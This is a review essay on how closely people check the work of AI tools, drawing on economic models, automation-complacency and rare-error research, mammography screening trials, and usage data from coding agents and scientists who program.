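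The two models differ in who is responsible for the lack of checking. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker checks less than the institution wants, while in Fahn and colleagues' model, the firm itself may decide that care costs too much and redesign the job without it. Fahn and colleagues' result assumes that AI helps passable work more than careful work. As evidence, they cite studies of writing and customer support in which weaker workers gained most, but those studies did not directly measure the effort of checking. If AI made errors much easier to find, it could narrow the gap in effort between careful and passable work, and the firm could pay less for care.

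Employers who can observe checking can also reward it directly. Huang and colleagues try a payment of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort. This shrinks the range of abilities for which AI leaves the institution worse off, but for the worker with α = β = 0.5, it raises the stopping point only from 87.5% to 90%, far short of 98.4%. Making the worker bear more of the loss from errors would also narrow the gap.

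### Wrong beliefs and related errors

All of these thresholds assume that the worker knows how reliable the AI is. In an extension, Huang and colleagues let the worker act on a belief about the AI that may be wrong, while the institution gets the actual result. Take the fast worker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, who should do the task by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. If this worker believes the figure is 70%, delegating without checking looks like a gain of 0.3. It actually lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 4.9. A worker who underestimates the AI does some tasks by hand that would have been better delegated. Across all workers, underestimating the AI reduces both the gains and the losses from having it.

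The formula for success also assumes that a worker who redoes a task after finding an error is as likely to succeed as on any other task. But the tasks the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. Suppose the worker succeeds on 75% of all tasks but on only 40% of those the AI gets wrong. With α = β = 0.5, finding an error is then worth 3.1 to the worker instead of 8, and the worker stops checking once the AI is right 68% of the time. The institution's threshold falls much less, from 98.4% to about 97%, so the gap between the two thresholds widens.

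Detection may have the same problem. A checker who shares the AI's misunderstanding of the task will miss the error however long or often they check. The multi-round version of the model treats each round as a fresh chance to find the error, so it overstates how useful repeated checks are in such cases. The model also leaves out lapses of attention and cases where the checker rejects correct work.

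The model's other main limitation is that it covers one worker doing one task once, so a check is worth only what it saves on that task. In a real job, checking also shows the worker how often the tool fails, which matters for every later task. A worker who has stopped checking may not notice when an update makes the tool worse, which is why Deming's companies have to keep sampling. Checking may also maintain the skill it requires. For both reasons, the model understates the value of a check to someone who will use the tool again.

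Huang and colleagues treat the cost of checking as fixed, which can also understate it. When a tool speeds up production, an hour of checking means giving up more output, as in the foraging argument. If that doubled the cost of effort for the worker with α = β = 0.5, the stopping point would fall from 87.5% to 75%. Their results therefore cover the effect of a more reliable tool but not the effect of a faster one.

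### Thirty-eight X-ray cases

Huang and colleagues apply their model to real data once, and they present this as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of the model. They use Collab-CXR, a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses that 33 clinicians made with and without an AI system's predictions. They pick one clinician and 38 cases, and count a diagnosis as a success only if it matches the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of the cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's predictions in 39.5%.

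From these rates they infer that the clinician found 9.3% of the AI's errors. With 38 cases, the rates correspond to 17, 14 and 15 successes, so the estimate depends on a single extra success. One more success would have doubled the estimate, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

The data also don't fit the model well. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the paper attributes much of this time to using the interface and subtracts it before estimating the cost of checking. It also excludes the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI diagnosis, because the model doesn't allow for them. The remaining figures imply that the clinician would do best to work without the AI, but this calculation assumes the clinician delegated every case and chose the best amount of checking. In the experiment, the researchers decided when the clinician saw the AI's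 predictions, so the clinician never chose whether to delegate.

The application provides no evidence on the gap between private and institutional benefit either. Huang and colleagues assume the institution's payoffs, and their values make a correct diagnosis worth exactly as much to the institution as to the clinician. A real test would need to record how much the same workers check as a tool's reliability changes, and what they and their employer each lose from an error.

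## Why people watch reliable tools less closely

In the last section's models, workers check less because checking is no longer worthwhile. People may also check less than they would choose to on reflection, because it is hard to keep looking for errors that almost never appear. Both causes appear in the records as fewer minutes spent on each item.

Psychologists who study pilots, plant operators and radiologists distinguish several ways that people come to check reliable tools less closely. Automation complacency means monitoring a reliable automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A programmer who has seen hundreds of sound changes from a coding agent might skim the next one even though it alters the payroll. Automation bias means following a tool's wrong advice, as when the programmer notices an odd line but approves it because an AI reviewer marked it safe. The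 prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also occurs without automation. For example, a guard who rarely finds weapons in luggage can miss a knife. A cut in checking is rational when the person correctly judges that a closer reading isn't worth the time.

Researchers can detect automation bias by comparing people who receive wrong advice with people who judge the same item without advice. They can test for the prevalence effect by showing people the same faulty items twice, first when many of the other items are faulty and then when few others are faulty. Complacency is harder to establish because researchers must first work out how much monitoring would have been enough.

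### A job that gets harder as the machine improves

The classic account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), describes process-control plants whose designers automated everything they could and left the operator to watch the controls and take over if they failed. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to that job. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants can use alarms instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken, and operators will not monitor equipment closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

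Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. A control computer processes more variables than a person can, and faster, so the operator can only check whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions.

Knowledge that people don't use also fades. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to prepare like this, and a reviewer who opens a long program an agent has just written is in much the same position.

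She also doubted the obvious remedies. Making the computer fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would stop trusting it. In one experiment she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

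Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants. Her paper does not measure how much monitoring declines as a system becomes more reliable.

### How much monitoring is enough

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a simple flight simulator to test how well people monitor an automatic system. Participants had to steer, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges, while the system dealt with most engine faults and missed the rest. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the faults that the system missed, while those with varying reliability caught 82%. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the missed faults. People therefore seem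 to watch a predictable system less closely mainly when they have other work to do.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that results like these show missed faults but do not prove complacency. A person with three tasks has to look away from each some of the time, so even someone who divides attention optimally will be looking at the fuel when some engine faults occur. To show complacency, they argued, a researcher must state the optimal sampling rate (how often the person ought to look) and then show that people look less often.

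A small invented model shows what this test requires. Let each look at a machine cost c, let an unnoticed fault do harm h per hour, let λ be the number of faults per hour, and let T be the hours between looks. If faults are rare, one goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is

c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). With c = 1, h = 50 and one fault every 100 hours, the operator should look every two hours. If a better machine has one fault every 400 hours, the operator should look every four hours. The operator now notices a fault two hours after it starts, on average, instead of one, and is still doing the job correctly. Looking only every eight hours would be complacent and would raise the cost from 0.5 to 0.625 per hour. Looking every two hours out of habit would cost the same 0.625, because of the wasted looks.

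*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of test to data from an earlier flight simulation. In its model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than this strategy, which is consistent with complacency, but they became more efficient over time. The paper treats this improvement as evidence against complacency, because participants made careless by a good record should have become less efficient as the record grew longer. This conclusion depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing a fault, since different penalties would give a different best strategy.

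An employer who knows only that reviewers now spend less time on each item cannot tell whether they have become complacent, are sensibly saving effort, or have dropped a wasteful habit.

### When errors are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

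Sound reasoning can produce part of this effect. Suppose that a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as likely in a patient with a tumour as in a patient without one. If half of all patients have tumours, a patient with this shadow has an 80% chance of having one. If only 1% of patients have tumours, the chance is about 4%. A reader who regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad should therefore report the shadow when tumours are that common and ignore it when they are that rare. When tumours are rare, this reader will miss a larger share of them but make the fewest mistakes overall. But if missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reader should report any shadow with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being a tumour, which includes this one even when only 1% of patients have tumours.

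Haste and inattention also contribute. When experimenters let people correct their last answer, people caught their mistakes, which suggests that some of them had seen the target but answered too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention. These explanations call for different remedies, because a second look would help someone who answers too fast more than someone who saw the target and judged it harmless.

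A reviewer can miss a larger share of errors without missing more errors in total. The next table uses invented numbers to show this for a reviewer who checks every item a tool produces. A better tool cuts the share of items with an error from 20% to 2%. The reviewer now sees few errors, and misses 30% of them instead of 10%.

| | Old tool | Better tool | Better tool, triple output |
|---|---|---|---|
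| Items checked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Items with an error | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| Errors missed if the reviewer had stayed as sharp as before | 20 | 2 | 6 |

The reviewer now misses three times the share of errors, but only 6 get through instead of 20 because the error rate fell to a tenth of what it was. For a fixed number of items, fewer errors get through as long as the share missed grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. If the tool had only halved the error rate, to 10%, and the share missed had still tripled, 30 errors would have got through. Even with the better tool, tripling the output would let 18 errors through, almost as many as before.

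The last row shows that the prevalence effect itself causes four errors per 1,000 items. An organisation that compares only the totals before and after adopting the tool will see an improvement and may never learn about those four errors.

### Less effort without more trust

People who put less effort into checking a tool's answers do not necessarily trust the tool more. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants judged 30 statements each and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with accuracy. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, based on the output of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had no web access in the experiment. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 80% of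 the statements given an 80% probability were true, and they told participants so. Participants could look things up, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. When the AI's rating was 100%, they spent about 40% less time than when it was 50%, and they were also less likely to use outside sources. Despite spending less time when the AI was certain, they followed it too little. Whenever its rating was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average to go along with it. Overall they got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI every time.

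Overconfidence explains how both can be true. Someone who sees a rating of 90% may skip the search, half remember a fact that points the other way, and answer "false" on the strength of it. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far participants' judgements departed from the best use of their own information and the AI's. Correcting the excess weight that people gave to their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Correcting the weight they gave to the AI would have added only 0.1. (The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way.)

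In a second stage, a new group of participants made 80,000 judgements under several arrangements. In some, the AI decided the clear cases by itself and people saw only the uncertain ones. Statements that no person saw count as zero seconds in the table.

| Who judges the statements | Human time per statement | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 48.3 seconds | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 44.6 seconds | 72.3% |
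| AI on clear cases, people on the rest with its rating | 20.0 seconds | 74.9% |
| AI on clear cases, people on the rest without its rating | 16.0 seconds | 74.7% |
| AI alone | none | 73.3% |

Showing people the AI's rating cut the time they spent by about 8% and still made them more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort hardly changed how often people's own information would have led them to the right answer, except on statements the AI rated very likely false, where it lowered that rate by almost three percentage points. Removing the clear cases from people's work cut more than half of the remaining time and raised accuracy again. People still helped on the uncertain statements, so combining them with the AI worked better than using the AI alone.

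Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which lower effort did more damage. Recruiters who received more precise AI recommendations cut their effort by nearly 40%, enough that a less precise AI led to better decisions overall.

Checking was also easier in the fact-checking experiment than it is in most offices. Participants knew how often the AI was right at each rating and learned within seconds whether each statement was true. A chatbot's report usually comes without a calibrated probability for each claim, and its reader may never find out which claims were wrong. Participants also judged single statements by other people with a language model's help, which is easier than finding faults in a long text the model wrote.

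### Radiologists and mammograms

Screening mammography is a good place to study the prevalence effect among experts because cancers are rare and missing one is serious. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session.

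That is a large difference on identical images, but 30% of 50 cancers is only 15 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Prevalence also wasn't the only thing that differed from the clinic. No healthy woman would be called back for more tests because of an answer given in the session, so the radiologists had less reason to hold back a suspicion.

Radiologists are also open to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced readers, but even they dropped from 82% to 46%. The study compared wrong suggestions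 with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of each gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave.

A large Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows that detection can improve even when radiologists do less reading. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other arm, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The readers also used the AI as decision support.

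*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 were detected in the AI-supported arm and 5.1 in the standard arm, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, in which the detection rate was 29% higher with AI support (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000) and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

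Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The AI-supported arm had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the AI-supported arm was not worse than the standard arm by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

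Human reading fell because the researchers decided in advance that the AI's score would determine which examinations got a second reader. The 44% cut, from two readings per woman to about 1.1, means that roughly one examination in eight still got one. In a separate retrospective study, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Roughly combining these figures suggests that about 4.5% of the double-read examinations contained a cancer that screening could find, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the rest. This sorting should make most of the cancers easier for readers to notice, because cancer is less rare among the examinations that are read twice.

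It also makes cancers even rarer among the examinations that one radiologist reads alone. In the same retrospective study, only 45% of interval cancers had received the top score, so under MASAI's rule most would have had a single reader. Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, and a second reader would not have found those either. MASAI doesn't show whether its radiologists became less careful with low-scoring examinations, because the trial measured the number of readings but not how long they took, and the AI's help could have made up for some loss of care.

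### From the laboratory to expert work

The oldest laboratory results apply least well to expert checking. In the vigilance experiments behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit, people waited for brief signals that disappeared if they looked away. A mammogram or a program stays on the screen until the expert moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes in comparing vigilance tasks with screening. A tired expert can stop and come back. The flight-simulator experiments also gave people several tasks at once, and the competing tasks seem to have caused much of the poor monitoring. Those results may therefore apply more to a colleague who reviews a change between meetings than to one who sets aside an hour for it.

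The prevalence effect has held up better outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as hard to reduce. Experts may differ from amateurs in other ways, though. Radiologists in an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite had the opposite problem to the fact-checkers' overconfidence. On a scale where 1 is the right weight if the two sources of information are independent, the radiologists gave their own information 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, while the fact-checkers gave their own 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, experts who check an AI's work might waste effort on correct answers as well as miss wrong ones.

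Reviewing code, an analysis or a proof differs from looking for a shape in a picture, because the reviewer has to understand the work first and the error may be something missing. Medical screening programmes can count misses by following patients until the next examination, but few employers follow up the AI-written documents their staff have approved. The evidence from images makes it plausible that reviewers of such work miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones. It doesn't show how much larger that share is, or whether holding reviewers accountable for the result would keep them alert.

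The prevalence effect depends on how rare each kind of error is, as well as how rare errors are overall. It can therefore matter for AI-written work, even though such work probably contains errors far more often than mammograms show cancers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though they may also have missed the rarest items because they knew them less well. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects a dozen small faults in an agent's code every day could overlook a security hole of a kind that turns up once in a thousand changes.

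## How much practitioners check their own AI-assisted work

Programmers and scientists who use AI in their own work decide for themselves how closely to check it, usually before anyone else sees the result, whereas the radiologists and volunteers in the last section's studies checked what somebody else gave them. There is little evidence that programmers and scientists now check more. In a randomised trial that recorded programmers' screens, reviewing AI output became a new part of the job but took up less than a tenth of their time. People who use coding agents approve fewer of the agent's actions one by one as they gain experience. Scientists describing how they had checked AI-written code most often said that they ran it.

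### Screen recordings from a randomised trial

The most direct measurement comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers of large open-source projects listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Those were leading models between February and June 2025, but much better ones have since replaced them.

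The researchers watched recordings of the developers' screens and labelled each activity to within about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. They spent a smaller share of their time than usual writing code and looking for information.

That 9% includes cleaning up, which is correction rather than checking. It leaves out testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately, and the checking that people do in their heads as they write code by hand. The developers wrote less by hand when they had AI, so although they clearly gained a new checking task, their total checking may not have risen. They also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so they may have given each line less attention.

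The developers took reviewing seriously. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and either tried another prompt or gave up on the rest. When asked, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes. But the high rejection rate also reflects how often those models were wrong. Better models give developers less reason to check, so the 2025 figures may overstate how much they check now.

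The trial couldn't test whether people use saved time for checking, because tasks took these developers 19% longer on average when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. People who are that wrong about how long they worked may also be wrong about how carefully they read, which is a reason to give the recordings more weight than the claim by 75% that they read every line.

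The developers also had unusually good reasons to check their work. They earned $150 an hour regardless of how many tasks they finished, and their projects had strict standards for new code. A programmer with an output target might well review less.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both results are compatible with AI making no difference. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than in early 2025.

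METR has not published a new figure for reviewing time, and one would now be harder to get because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. A recording of such a session might show someone reading one agent's code while two other agents run unobserved. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they chose to write, differed depending on whether they could use AI. That would affect how much they checked, but METR doesn't say whether quality and testing rose or fell with AI.

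In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. METR has tentative doubts about the size of the reported gains, and its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. If the respondents are even roughly right, many people now have the spare time that the developers in the first trial lacked. The survey measured speed and value, but not how much of that time people spend checking their work.

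### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could also let it run without asking and interrupt it if something looked wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's use of these options changed with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.

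Some of the rise in interruptions probably follows from the fall in approvals. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but a user who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt it. Experienced users may therefore have changed how they supervise the agent without spending less time supervising it. In the following invented example, three users each supervise an agent through 100 actions.

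| | Approves each action | Watches, then reads the result | Leaves the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals recorded | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Interruptions recorded | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time spent on prompts | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent watching | 0 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time spent reading the finished code | 0 | 6 minutes | 0 |
| Total attention | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

The second user spends as much time as the first and is the only one who reads the finished code. The third user happens to glance at the screen in time to stop one mistake but never looks at the code. The second and third users have identical records of approvals and interruptions, so those records can't show whether the amount of checking has changed.

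Approving an agent's actions is different from checking its work. At a permission prompt, the user decides whether the agent may do something, such as delete a file. A user can approve a hundred harmless commands without learning whether the resulting program is correct, or ignore all the prompts and then read every line of the code.

The rise in interruptions may also be smaller than it looks. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often. New users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, but longer turns could cancel out the rise. If a new user's turns contain ten actions each, interrupting 5% of turns means one interruption every 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns contain 20 actions each, interrupting 9% of turns means one every 222.

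Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged more than four a day. Anthropic could follow users across sessions because Claude Code is its own product, but for the same reason the findings cover only one tool. The company also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

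Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many users were paying little attention to prompts to approve commands. Users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. They may be concentrating on plans because a bad approach is easy to change at that stage. But users can reject a plan because they have changed their minds or gave a vague instruction, and a careful user would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the commands were safe.

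An experiment in the same article gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which command people ought to refuse. They had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session they replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

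The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they could not lose any work by approving a bad command. Developers with a real database to protect might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support a product decision. Since August 14, 2026, most new sessions on its individual and team plans have used an automated check in place of manual approval. Before that change, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about certain kinds of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A fall in manual approvals after the change is even weaker evidence of what users would choose.

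### How often researchers step in

Intervening during a task is closer to checking the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its research staff used coding agents in the first seven months of 2026. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

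That suggests people were following many of the longer tasks, but it doesn't show how closely. One short message during a day's worth of work counts as an intervention, whether it corrects an error, answers a question or adds a new request. Someone who didn't intervene may still have read the finished result carefully. The figure also covers only successful tasks. Interventions may have been less common in failed tasks, if stepping in helped tasks succeed, or more common, if failed tasks went wrong in more ways.

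The amount of agent work limits how closely people can follow it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A researcher who watched one agent at a time and did nothing else could follow about a third of that. Researchers could still check the other two-thirds, because reading a finished piece of work takes much less time than watching an agent produce it. But those who run several agents at once have to do most of their checking on results or at selected moments. OpenAI's figures don't include the time researchers spend checking.

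### Scientists who write code

Many scientists write programs to analyse data or run simulations, often with little training in software development. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *More code, less validation*, surveyed 868 of them, nearly all in the United States, in July and August 2025. They asked about four practices that can help catch errors: testing, code review, version control (keeping a record of every change) and continuous integration (running checks automatically whenever the code changes). All four practices were unfamiliar to 191 respondents.

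Those who used AI also rated statements about their productivity with it, such as whether they completed tasks faster. People with less programming experience gave higher ratings, as did those who used the four practices less. The best single predictor of perceived productivity was how many lines of AI-written code a person typically accepted at once, with a correlation of 0.31, which accounted for about a tenth of the variation. One of the statements was about producing more lines of code, but the correlation was still 0.28 without it.

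Experience mattered most among scientists who made little use of the four practices. Let D be a person's score for using them and L the base-10 logarithm of their years of programming experience plus one. The fitted model is then

perceived productivity = 4.45 − 0.217D − 0.554L + 0.207DL

on a scale from 1 to 5. For a scientist with a score of 1, the prediction is 4.1 after one year of programming and 3.8 after 20 years. With a score of 2.7, it is 3.9 in both cases. The researchers suggest that when scientists have no formal checks, experience may make them more critical of AI-written code. This is a guess made after seeing the data, and the model explains only 4% of the variation.

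A survey taken at one point in time can't show what caused these patterns. People who skip checks may feel more productive because checking would have slowed them down or exposed errors. Or beginners may in fact gain the most from AI, and people may accept longer blocks of code on tasks where the tool works well. Accepting a block also doesn't mean leaving it unchecked. A few respondents said they generated the outline of a whole project and then rewrote much of it.

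The survey's questions were also about general habits, not what respondents did with AI-written code, and it didn't measure whether their code was correct. It therefore can't establish the "less validation" claimed in its original title. The current version has a more neutral title, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program*, and its abstract no longer ends with a warning about the integrity of research code.

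### How the scientists checked AI-written code

The same survey asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, classified 506 of the answers. The percentages in the table overlap because many people described more than one check.

| Check | Share of accounts |
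|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
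| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts mentioned only one check. Running the code shows that it doesn't crash, but a program that silently drops a third of the patients from a dataset can run without an error. Some respondents guarded against this by running the code on a small file they had made, for which they already knew the right answer. Others compared the result with a published one or with the output of an earlier version of the program. These checks use evidence from outside the conversation with the AI, unlike asking the same AI to explain its code.

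How much people checked depended partly on the task. Of the 88 accounts about fixing an error, 31 mentioned running the code and nothing else. Only 7 of the 59 accounts about mathematical or scientific computing did so, and more than half of the 59 described at least two checks. Just running the code is reasonable if the error was a missing bracket, but an error message can also disappear because the AI has removed the calculation that caused it. A glance may be enough for a change to a graph's colours. Because the amount of checking needed varies with the task, O'Brien and colleagues don't conclude that scientists check too little.

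The answers probably leave out some checks. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have looked closely at the results, and the researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant automated tests. Among the same 506 people, 28.7% said they regularly used one common type of automated test and 33.6% said they regularly used code review. Far fewer mentioned either when describing their AI task. Many of the tasks were too small to need them, so these people hadn't necessarily dropped their habits when they used AI. But a scientist's general habits are a poor guide to how they checked a particular piece of AI-written code.

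People also check in stages, which a short written answer may not show. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ken Gu and others, who watched 22 professional analysts check data analyses produced by AI. The analysts first worked out what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they turned to the data to see whether the result made sense. An analyst who notices nothing odd in the procedure may never check the data.

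Some respondents admitted they checked less as the work became harder. One said that as code grew longer or more complicated, they read less of it and more often just ran it to see what happened. Another usually reviewed the code only after finding that it worked, and added, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

These accounts come from 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and few used agents. An agent can now run its own code, fix errors and write tests, so it can do the check that scientists mentioned most. O'Brien and colleagues expect that scientists may move from devising checks to judging whether the agent's checks were suitable. The survey doesn't show whether that takes them more time or less.

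### Confidence and distrust

People who feel sure that they can judge AI output haven't necessarily checked it more. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how confident they were in evaluating the AI's work on the task they had described. This confidence barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It correlated more with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). So when scientists say they are sure an output is right, they may be expressing trust in the tool or in their own skill.

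Scientists who had programmed for less than about four years tended to trust the AI more than themselves on the task, while more experienced scientists trusted themselves more. Yet the experienced scientists didn't report more checks or noticeably different ones. They may still have checked better, because someone who knows what a plausible result looks like can learn more from the same check.

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, had asked similar questions in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, published in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical evaluation of its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Lee and colleagues also found that AI shifted people's critical effort from producing work towards verifying the AI's output and fitting it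 into their own work. People can therefore spend a larger share of their thinking on checking even if they think less in total.

Confidence may not cause people to check less. An easy task gives people good reason both to trust the AI and to check it lightly. Checking less can also keep confidence high, because people who don't look for errors find fewer of them. Lee and colleagues relied on what people said about their own thinking, so they could not measure how many errors anyone missed. The earlier fact-checking experiment showed that people who put in less effort don't necessarily trust the AI more.

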